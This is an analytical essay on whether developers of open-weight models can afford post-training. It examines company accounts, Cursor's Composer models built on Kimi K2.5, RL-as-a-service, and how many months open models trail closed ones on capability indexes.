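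Delaying the weights avoids the legal problem, because nobody can host files that the developer has not published. Lambert recalls that Chinese developers used to publish weights within hours or days of finishing RL, or perhaps a week. RedMonk now puts the usual wait for a Chinese model at 10 to 14 days and thinks the motive is probably commercial. Tunguz (2026) says Kimi K3 went on sale on 16 July, which would make Moonshot its only host for 11 of the 99 days before K3.1 Pro came out. Moonshot was the only host of K3.1 Pro for 12 days.

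Each of those days is probably worth more than a later one, because interest is highest just after a launch. But Moonshot could not take full advantage of them. Lambert described its paid interface in K3's first week as "totally broken" under the demand, and a company without enough computing power cannot serve all the customers it gains from a delay. Seven providers were selling K3 on the day the weights came out, although Lambert had expected its size to give Moonshot some further protection, since hosts would need time to run such a large model well. Brand had predicted something like this, because developers now give chosen partners the weights in advance.

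A developer may delay releasing a model's weights for non-commercial reasons. Z.ai says that it completes safety assessments and strengthens a model's safeguards before publishing its weights, and that it tested GLM-5.3 with outside security teams. Before launching GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper sister model, it also tested that model in public under a false name. Users of two services, OpenRouter and OpenCode, ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days, and no other host could take any of that traffic. Even if Z.ai earned little from the trial, it learned how the model performed on real work.

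### What two companies' accounts show

It is hard to tell from the accounts of a company like Alibaba or Nvidia whether its open models make money. Z.ai and MiniMax are easier to judge, because both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and earn nearly all of their income from AI models. The table takes most of Z.ai's dollar figures from Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* and MiniMax's figures from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. Neither set of accounts has been audited.

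| First half of 2026 ($ million) | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 | 117 |
| Gross profit | 37 | 21 |
| Research and development | 317 | 297 |
| Loss for the period | 308 | 358 |
| Gross profit as a share of research and development | 12% | 7% |

Sales at both companies fall far short of research costs, so for now investors are paying for most of the training. MiniMax says it met its cash needs mainly from financing. Its cash balance rose from $1,050 million to $1,323 million in those six months, even though it lost $358 million. Z.ai lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, which CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes mainly to research costs. In June 2026 Z.ai, then using the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, proposed to issue new shares on China's Sci-Tech Board (*Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board*, 2026).

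The research figures cover much more than post-training, including pretraining, failed experiments and, at MiniMax, video models. More than a third of MiniMax's revenue comes from its consumer products, including the video generator Hailuo AI, so its accounts are less informative about open language models than Z.ai's.

Supporters of open releases can point out that research spending is falling relative to revenue. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent more than 8 yuan on research for every yuan of revenue; a year later it spent just over 2. MiniMax's ratio fell from about 4 to 2.5. At its current gross margin, Z.ai would need about eight and a half times its present revenue to cover its present research spending, though its revenue grew fivefold in the past year. MiniMax would need about 14 times its revenue, which grew nearly fourfold. But research spending keeps growing too. It rose by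 a third at Z.ai and more than doubled at MiniMax.

Comparing the two half-years also gives a rough idea of how much gross profit extra research brings in. Z.ai spent 537 million yuan more on research than in the first half of 2025 and made 156 million yuan more gross profit, or about 29 fen for each extra yuan. MiniMax made about 10 cents for each extra dollar. These are not true returns, because some of the growth would have happened anyway and some of the research will bring in profit later. But Z.ai has been releasing a new version of GLM about every two months, so each model has little time to earn back its cost. If the returns are this low, both companies are spending more than their present sales justify, in the hope of much larger sales in future.

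Sceptics answer that investors can quickly change their minds. RedMonk expects start-ups that give away their weights to face growing questions about how they will make money, and thinks the uncertain economics may explain why some developers have already moved to closed licences. Brand remarked in July that the share prices of both companies had just fallen badly. MiniMax has some protection, because its cash would last a little over two years if it kept losing money at the rate of the first half of 2026, excluding share-based pay and other non-cash items.

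Closed developers have relied on investors too, so losses alone do not prove that openness is the problem. But according to Tunguz, Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter in July 2026, and Z.ai is much further from supporting itself. Its gross profit would cover only about an eighth of its current research spending, even if it spent nothing on sales and administration.

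## The case that other companies do the post-training

Even if Moonshot earned nothing from improving its models, a company that sells a product built on them might pay to improve them. In the earlier example, a product company that kept 80 per cent of the value of its improvements would spend 64 million dollars on them, even if the original developer spent only 4 million.

The investment firm Heavybit argues in *The Base Layer Will Be Open* (2026) that a company can avoid two costs by starting from open weights and applying RL with its own data. A company that trains a model from scratch has to pay to teach it basic reasoning again, and one that rents a frontier model pays for knowledge of physics and biology that a product like a code editor never uses.

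### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, the best-known example, makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell competing coding agents at low flat rates. That left Cursor with little freedom to set its own prices, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

On 19 March 2026 Cursor launched its own coding model, Composer 2, without naming the base model. Within a day, a developer inspecting the product's network traffic found a model identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then confirmed that Composer 2 started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and "the rest is from our training", according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*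 (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reposted, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks. The statement did not include the terms, so it is unclear how much Moonshot earned.

By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times as much compute on the final model as Moonshot had. Some of that compute went to further pretraining on code rather than post-training. The figure also leaves out research and development, which takes about 80 per cent of the compute behind a leading model, according to rough estimates that Lambert cites. Cursor did not have to repeat Moonshot's experiments, so Moonshot contributed more to Composer 2 than its quarter of the final model's compute suggests.

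The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks after the extra pretraining, then large-scale RL. During RL, the model worked in copies of Cursor's product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. Each attempt ran on a separate virtual computer, and Cursor's platform can manage hundreds of thousands of these in one cluster. The model earned rewards for correct code, good coding style and clear communication. It lost points for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished, and for taking too long over easy requests. Cursor earns money from subscribers who stay, so it has more reason than an open developer to pay for qualities like these.

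The table gives the percentage scores in Cursor's report for Composer 2, its starting model and two closed models. Cursor ran the tests itself, except for Claude Opus 4.6's 58.0 on Terminal-Bench, which is the official leaderboard's score for the model running in Claude Code. The models' own developers published the figures in brackets. CursorBench tasks come from Cursor engineers' real work. In SWE-bench Multilingual, models fix bugs in public code, and in Terminal-Bench they complete tasks through a computer's command line.

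| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench and passed Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored almost 9 points higher than Kimi K2.5 when Cursor ran both models, but less than 1 point higher than the score Moonshot published for Kimi K2.5. The clearest gain is on work that resembles Cursor's own. CursorBench's tasks do not come from public code that models may have memorised, but Cursor wrote the test and trained the model for the same kind of work.

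The RL seems to have added some ability. Researchers have argued that RL often just makes a model more consistent at problems it could already sometimes solve. Cursor checked this by also counting the problems the model solved at least once in several attempts. That number rose during training along with the average score, so the model was probably learning to solve new problems too.

The starting model still matters a lot. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave a Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained each version with the same RL. The versions that were better at predicting code before RL also scored higher after it. A downstream developer therefore gets less from its RL budget if it starts from a weak model.

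In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights but trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one example from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's existing tests used to score the result. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training now accounted for 85 per cent of the compute. If Moonshot's compute stayed the same, Cursor's rose from three times that amount to nearly six times. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents, so Cursor's tests are no longer the only evidence. The standard version costs a tenth as much per token as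 Claude Opus 4.6 did, though the faster default version costs six times the standard price.

Cursor may not build on open weights for much longer. In the same announcement, it said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A company that can't afford pretraining has a strong reason to start from someone else's weights, but Cursor has much less need to now that it has SpaceX's chips.

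### Private versions of open tools

Few companies could repeat Cursor's work with free software. Lambert observes that AI companies often develop open-source training tools into internal versions, while the free versions fall behind. His main example is large-scale RL on mixture-of-experts models. He wrote in May 2026 that "no truly open recipe exists" for it.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them to process each token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, so it is cheap to run for its size. But the router makes RL harder. Developers usually generate the model's attempts with one program and adjust its weights with another, and small rounding differences can lead the two programs to pick different experts for the same token. The training program then miscalculates how likely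 the model was to write that token and uses the wrong probability to adjust the weights.

Cursor's solution is to record which experts the model used during each attempt and make the training program use the same ones, unless the choice looks implausible. Its technical report explains the method, so others can copy it, but they would also need the rest of the system. Cursor trained on its own internal platform and paid Fireworks to generate the attempts.

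Lambert's claim probably still held in October 2026 for models as large as K2.5. *Arctic-SWE*, published that month by the data company Snowflake, reports a test of two public RL recipes for coding agents. Snowflake used them to train a small model on just 160 tasks, all of which the model could already solve at least occasionally. Both recipes raised the model's reward to about 70 per cent, but the reward then collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks under one recipe, and fell to 36 per cent within two updates before recovering under the other. The recipes may have performed worse because Snowflake applied them to a different model and different tasks. Snowflake's own recipe was more stable and raised a model with 4 billion parameters from 47.4 to 62.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug fixing. That result is useful for small models, but it doesn't show that the recipe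 would work on K2.5, which is about 260 times as large.

### Post-training as a service

A company without these tools can rent them. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up that makes the Inkling models, sells a service called Tinker. The customer supplies the data and the code that scores the model's answers, and Tinker's computers generate the answers and update the weights. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers can choose models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. Customers can therefore fine-tune a very large model without an open recipe, though Lambert doubts that partly closed services like Tinker can provide the benefits of a fully open system.

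Thinking Machines also gives away models to attract customers to the service. When it released the first Inkling in July 2026, it said the model was not the strongest available and recommended it as a starting point for customisation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) lists the model's handling of images and audio among the reasons for this recommendation. The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’* reports that the company plans to earn its money from Tinker rather than Inkling.

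But a rival service can offer fine-tuning of Inkling, just as Tinker offers fine-tuning of Kimi. Thinking Machines would then face the same competition as a developer whose models other firms host. It has given itself a head start with Inkling 2 Small. According to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*, the company offered the model through Tinker in November and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety tests.

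Thinking Machines says that business customers have used Tinker to train models that beat frontier models at their particular tasks. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and customers whose training failed are less likely to publish the results. *Open Weight Durability* is favorable to the business model but describes its profitability as unproven.

In *Rethinking RL as a Service and the Position of RL Infrastructure*, Wang (2026) argues that most business customers would do better to keep using a frontier model and write better prompts, let the model search the company's documents, or build tools that guide it through a task. These changes take less time than post-training and carry over when a better frontier model comes out, which happens every few weeks. A company that has fine-tuned an older open-weight model may instead have to repeat the training. Wang thinks post-training might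 need to become 100 times faster before it suits most businesses.

Wang allows two exceptions: companies with data too sensitive to send to a frontier developer, and companies that use so much AI that a cheaper model would save them a lot. Suppose a company spends $2 million on post-training and then runs the resulting model for a tenth of what it now pays for a frontier model. If the new model stays useful for six months, the company breaks even only if it was already spending about $4.4 million a year on the frontier model. Cursor clearly spends enough. A law firm with a few hundred staff probably does not, though its data might be sensitive enough to qualify.

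Wang's essay gives no data on returns, so the size of the market is uncertain. It seems likely that a few companies with heavy use will pay for a lot of post-training and most others for little or none.

### A model of the bargain

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the original developer and the company that fine-tunes its model would behave if each tried to maximise its own payoff. The revenue split described earlier comes from this paper. At openness ω, the original developer receives δ(1 − ω) of each unit of revenue plus εω in reputation.

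The developer, which they call the generalist, begins with a model whose performance is α₀. The game then has three steps:

1. The generalist and the fine-tuning company, called the specialist, bargain over δ.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve it, raising its performance to α₁. The revenue equals α₁.

The specialist keeps 1 − δ(1 − ω) of the revenue. Fine-tuning costs it (α₁ − α₀)²/ω, so a large improvement costs disproportionately more than a small one, and any improvement costs more if the model is less open. The specialist also pays cωα₁ to run the model. Its most profitable choice is

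α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2

The expression in square brackets is what the specialist keeps from each unit of revenue after paying to run the model. If this amount is negative, the specialist does not use the model. Otherwise, it improves the model by half this amount multiplied by the openness. Openness encourages fine-tuning by making it cheaper and by leaving the specialist more of the revenue.

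The generalist pays α₀ω to document and release the model and c(1 − ω)α₁ to host it. The table shows what happens without regulation when α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01.

| Openness | Specialist's improvement | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.85 | 1.24 |

The generalist does best by keeping its model closed, even though the specialist would do best if it were fully open. Part of the generalist's loss from opening the model comes from a questionable assumption, that opening it fully costs as much as the unimproved model would earn. Without that cost, the generalist's payoff at full openness would be 0.15, still less than it gets by staying closed. The assumption matters more for a weak model. If α₀ is 0.1 and release costs nothing, the generalist's best choice is an openness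 of about 0.6, because most of the revenue then comes from the specialist's work.

The table holds δ fixed, but in the full game the companies negotiate it. Qiu and colleagues mainly assume that the companies choose the value that maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard rule called Nash bargaining. The researchers found these values by computer search because no simple formula exists. Generalists with strong models usually keep them closed. Those with weak models may open them partly, since the specialist's improvements can raise total revenue enough to compensate. If the bargain gives the generalist no direct revenue (δ = 0), it opens the model fully and relies on its reputation.

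Regulation can change these choices. Qiu and colleagues consider a penalty for models that fall short of a legal standard of openness. Some penalties push the generalist to open a weak model, which leaves both companies better off. When the model is strong, though, penalties can increase fine-tuning only if they leave the generalist worse off.

The model gives limited support to the idea that downstream developers can replace the original developer's post-training. The generalist spends on α₀ before the game begins, so the model does not show whether that spending would fall. It does show that the specialist would do nothing extra to make up for a weaker start, because the improvement in the formula does not depend on α₀. If the generalist skipped some post-training and α₀ fell by 0.2, α₁ would also fall by 0.2.

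This follows from assuming that fine-tuning costs depend only on the size of the improvement. If improving a weak model were cheaper than improving a strong one, the specialist would make up some of the loss. The economic model also leaves out rival specialists and hosting companies that use open weights without bargaining.

### Gains that stay inside products

Customers can use Composer 2.5 only through Cursor. In May 2026, anyone could download the coding model Kimi K2.5, but not the improvements Cursor had made with several times as much computing. A comparison between the best open-weight model and the best closed one would not count those improvements on the open side. Downstream post-training can therefore give many businesses better products while open-weight models fall further behind closed ones.

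Cursor has good reason to keep its weights private, since publishing them would reduce its income, as it does for other open developers. Heavybit is enthusiastic about companies building on open weights, but it still asks who will pay to develop them and places its hopes largely on Nvidia.

Tinker's customers can also keep their improvements private. Thinking Machines promises never to train on their data, which is probably essential for attracting banks and other cautious businesses. The promise also means a bank's improvements to Inkling do not automatically make the next Inkling better.

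Some benefits reach other developers. Cursor has published its training methods and released some of its low-level software, and Moonshot gained publicity, and perhaps income, from Composer 2. These benefits could help the next open-weight model, but someone still has to pay for the training run.

Specialised improvements may also do little for general capability, even if a company shares them. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, worked with the start-up Applied Compute to train a bug-finding model with RL. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling et al., 2026) compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real bugs and avoiding false alarms. On tests similar to its training tasks, the model closed a 0.09 gap with Opus. On less familiar tests, it narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29 but remained far behind.

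A few downstream developers publish their weights. In November 2025 the American start-up Deep Cogito released a 671-billion-parameter model post-trained from a DeepSeek base, according to The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company"*. Deep Cogito claimed the model could compete with the best open and closed models. Releases like this can improve the best downloadable model, but Deep Cogito then finds it as hard as DeepSeek does to recover what it spent.

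## How many months open models trail on general capability indexes

If open developers spend too little on post-training, their models should fall further behind the best closed ones. Several groups measured this gap in 2026, and their estimates for individual models range from about six weeks to eight months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what they measured.

### Lag and capability gap

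The lag on a given date is the time since the frontier first reached the level of that date's best open-weight model. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed and best open-weight models on that date. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The lag was 3.4 months, counted from when GPT-5.4 reached that level, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60, so the capability gap was nine points.

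The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, whereas the capability gap stays the same until either side sets a new record, and then it jumps. This makes the gap easy to quote at a flattering moment. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, announced in July 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to "just 3%", though it acknowledged in a chart caption that "the gap resets every release cycle." On 17 July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points below Claude Fable 5. By mid-September, Tom's Hardware reports, K3 was at 44 and the new Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. K3 had not got worse, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so some of the increase from three points to nine may come from the new tests.

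The lag measures how long ago frontier models reached the level open models have now. Estimating when open models will reach today's frontier requires a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), gives both figures for Kimi K3. It puts K3 about five months behind. It also projects from the trend for Chinese models that they will match Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it to a limited group of users (90 per cent band roughly 9 to 14 months). The forward figure is larger partly because Mythos Preview was a big jump, and partly because Anthropic's models were improving faster than Moonshot's or Z.ai's on this measure.

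### Epoch's four months

The estimate of four months comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, which it estimates from results on many benchmarks. The statistics come from exam design, where they help examiners compare students and questions on one scale. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with capability C should then score

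1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results at once. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 50 per cent on it, and a model with an ECI of 158 should score about 69 per cent. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can share a scale.

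In May 2026 Epoch AI used these scores to calculate a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, the calculation goes like this:

1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those already available.
2. Draw a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and estimate every model's ECI again. Repeat this many times. Each new set is a bootstrap sample.
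3. Compare the open-weight model with each past record holder in every sample. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, it counts as having caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was a model that the open one has caught up with, and count the days since.

In the third step, Epoch always compares two models within the same sample. If a sample leaves out a hard maths benchmark, both models' scores may shift. Comparing scores from different samples would make that shift look like a difference between the models.

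The lag averaged four months over those 148 days. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate ECI to exceed the closed model's, the average would be six months.

The two answers differ by two months entirely because of the 5 per cent rule, which lets an open-weight model pass if it is plausibly as good as an old record holder, even when it is probably worse. The rule also shortens the estimated lag when data is poor, because a model with few benchmark results has an uncertain score, which will come out ahead in more of the samples by chance.

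Epoch put the average capability gap at 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. It calculated this directly from the scores, without the 5 per cent rule, so the figure is more comparable with the six-month lag than with the four-month one. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 259 days apart. OpenAI would take nearly seven months to gain 8 points at the rate of 14.3 points a year that scaling01 estimates for it.

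### Following one model

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. The table shows the closed models that set records around that time, using the best estimates in Epoch's data.

| Record holder | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
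| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

K2.6 beats GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it is ahead of the frontier as it stood until 18 November 2025. Its lag on the day of release was 153 days. DeepSeek released V4 Pro that same week, but Epoch's table has no ECI for it, so K2.6 stayed the best open-weight model with a score. The lag therefore grew by a day each day, reaching 191 days by 28 May, when Epoch's window closed.

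Unlike the lag, the capability gap stayed at 6.1 points for two days after K2.6 came out. It rose to almost 8 points on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, while the lag grew by one day as usual.

GLM-5.1, released two weeks before K2.6, shows why Epoch did not rely on best estimates alone. It scored 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. By best estimates it had not passed GPT-5, so it was 243 days behind. If it had scored 0.07 points higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and been only 140 days behind. Each of these scores is uncertain by several points, so a 0.07-point difference is too small to justify changing the estimated lag by more than three months.

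As an example with invented percentages, if K2.6 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro in 18 per cent of the bootstrap samples, than GPT-5.2 Pro in 9 per cent and than GPT-5.3 Codex in 3 per cent, the 5 per cent rule would count it as having caught up with GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro held the record until 5 February, so K2.6's lag on release would be 74 days instead of 153.

### Has the lag grown since 2025?

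In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, with a capability gap of about 7 points. Epoch describes the newer figures as slightly larger. The increase is weak evidence for the prediction that open models will fall behind.

The earlier period lasted nearly three years, and the later one lasted five months. Only two or three open-weight models set ECI records in those five months, so if Moonshot had finished K2.6 a few weeks sooner, the average would have been noticeably lower.

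Epoch also revises old scores as new benchmark results come in. GPT-5 scores 150 in both the October and May data, but OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.2 to 147.3. In October, Epoch could describe a 7-point gap as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but by May those two models were less than 3 points apart. Moonshot's first Kimi K2 rose even more, from 134.8 to 140.6. A change in the gap from 7 points to 8 is small compared with these revisions.

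### Lag on the day of release

Raschka's simpler approach was to count back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. He used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because the better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version, and he made no allowance for uncertainty in the scores.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on that day |
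|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. Ergo scored 323, so it did not set an open-weight record.

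K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when it first went on sale and 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights 12 days later.

These release-day lags of two or three months are shorter than Epoch's four to six months, but they are compatible with an average of four or five because the lag is at its lowest on release day. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and it would have been 194 days behind on 3 November, the day before the K3.1 Pro weights came out. The average lag over that period was therefore at most about 145 days, or nearly five months, and would be lower if another open-weight model overtook K3 on this index in the meantime.

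Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and K3.1 Pro was the first of the models Raschka lists to beat it, on 4 November. Open models therefore took at most 148 days to pass what had been the best publicly available model. Scaling01 put Fable 5 about one ECI point below Mythos Preview and expected Moonshot to reach Mythos Preview's level in late December. If the two indexes rank these models in roughly the same order, that forecast was slightly too pessimistic.

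### Measuring by length of task

Mozilla's full report estimates the lag using task length instead of a general index. METR, a research non-profit, times human experts on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which an AI model has a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Mozilla's fit to METR's data, closed models can handle tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach the same length about 4.4 months later.

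In the fit, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Over 4.4 months, the closed models' task length would grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. If open models trail by 4.4 months, they would handle tasks of a little under 6 hours when closed models can handle 10-hour tasks.

If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months, around July 2027, and then pull ahead. Pulling ahead seems unlikely if they have been improving quickly by following closed models, because they would have none left to follow. More likely, at least one of the two rates won't last or was measured poorly. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. The 4.4-month lag is close to Epoch's estimate, though, and deserves more trust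 than the doubling times.

### A gap that opens with each new method

Cloutier and colleagues divide the period since 2022 into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks with tools. Each era began when a closed developer made a new way of building models work. The researchers think it is a mistake to fit one trend line to the whole history, because developers master each set of benchmarks within a year or two, after which a high score no longer distinguishes one model from another. For each era, the researchers picked benchmarks from that time, set the best result on each to 100, and averaged the relative scores.

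At the start of each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, and the others then catch up. Llama 2 trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8 points in the first era, and DeepSeek R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 12.1 points at the start of the second. The table shows how long open models took to pass the first closed model of each era.

| Era | First closed model | Open model that passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
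| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17 to 20 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The range for the first era depends on whether the count starts with ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 or in March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Either way, the time roughly halves with each era.

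The cycle itself is plausible, and it explains why a lag measured over a few months can mislead. Measured that way, open models would have appeared to be falling behind just after o1 came out and catching up in mid-2025.

The halving is less convincing because it rests on three cases, and the choice of starting model in each was a matter of judgment. Cloutier and colleagues start the third era with Claude Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better on their benchmarks. Open models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2. On the ECI, Opus 4.5 never held the record, since it scored 149.9, just below the older GPT-5. The first era also included a much quicker catch-up. DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 points to 95.5, seven and a half months after GPT-4o came out. If that case represented its era, the time to catch up would hardly have changed between 2024 and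 2025.

Open developers caught up faster in the last two eras than in the first. The first had more to do with pretraining, while the last two began with advances in RL, first on checkable questions and then on long tasks with tools. If open developers were neglecting post-training, they should have taken longest to catch up in those two eras. However, Cloutier and colleagues attribute some of the speed to distillation, so it doesn't show that open developers paid for as much RL as their closed rivals.

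### Why the answers differ

Kimi K3 is a useful test because several people measured it. The table gives its lag on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot put it on sale, so the Progress Index entry is Raschka's figure minus 11 days.

| Measure | Kimi K3's lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, fitted trend | 2.9 |
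| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.8 |
| ECI, nearest closed models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, fitted trend | 6.1 |

The figures for the ECI and the Intelligence Index come from scaling01. The ECI figures use a preliminary score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated from early results because Epoch had not yet published a score.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and K3 did very well on both. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The ECI also accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so a strong result on an easy test cannot make up for a weak one on a hard test, as it can in a simple average.

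The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses statistics similar to Epoch's but gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Using the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb put the same model's lag at only 2.2 months, the smallest in that series. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, while yaroslavvb put its lag at 3.4 months. Some of CAISI's tests are unpublished, which probably also lengthens its lags.

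The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. No open-weight model scores exactly the same as an earlier closed one, so an analyst has to compare it with the next model up, the next model down or a smooth line through all of them. Scaling01 prefers the line because it treats both sides alike and a single release can't move it much, but that also makes it slow to register a real change. If K3 was a genuine break from the trend for Chinese models, the 6.1 months in the table overstates their lag.

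Some people distrust all the indexes and rely on their own judgement. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought its post-training was closer to the frontier than its pretraining, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about weak incentives. He also remarked that the lag was shorter than before but "the months are denser now". Release dates support this. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 213 days in the first era. At those rates, a four-month lag has grown from about half a release to more than two.

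These figures also apply only to users who have the hardware to run the best open-weight model. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's report puts the best open model that fits on one server 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single processor 23 points below. A company using its own modest machines will wait much longer than four months.

### Closed models that nobody outside can test

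These estimates all leave out some of the best closed models. Epoch includes a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and it warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Both omissions make the lag between open and closed developers look shorter than it is.

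Anthropic's models give an idea of the size of the error. Its employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and a limited launch followed on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, which scaling01 rates almost as highly, on 9 June. Raschka counts Ergo's lag of 175 days from 9 June. Counting from 7 April would make it 238 days, and counting from 24 February would make it 280, or more than nine months. The last figure is uncertain because the version employees used in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic launched.

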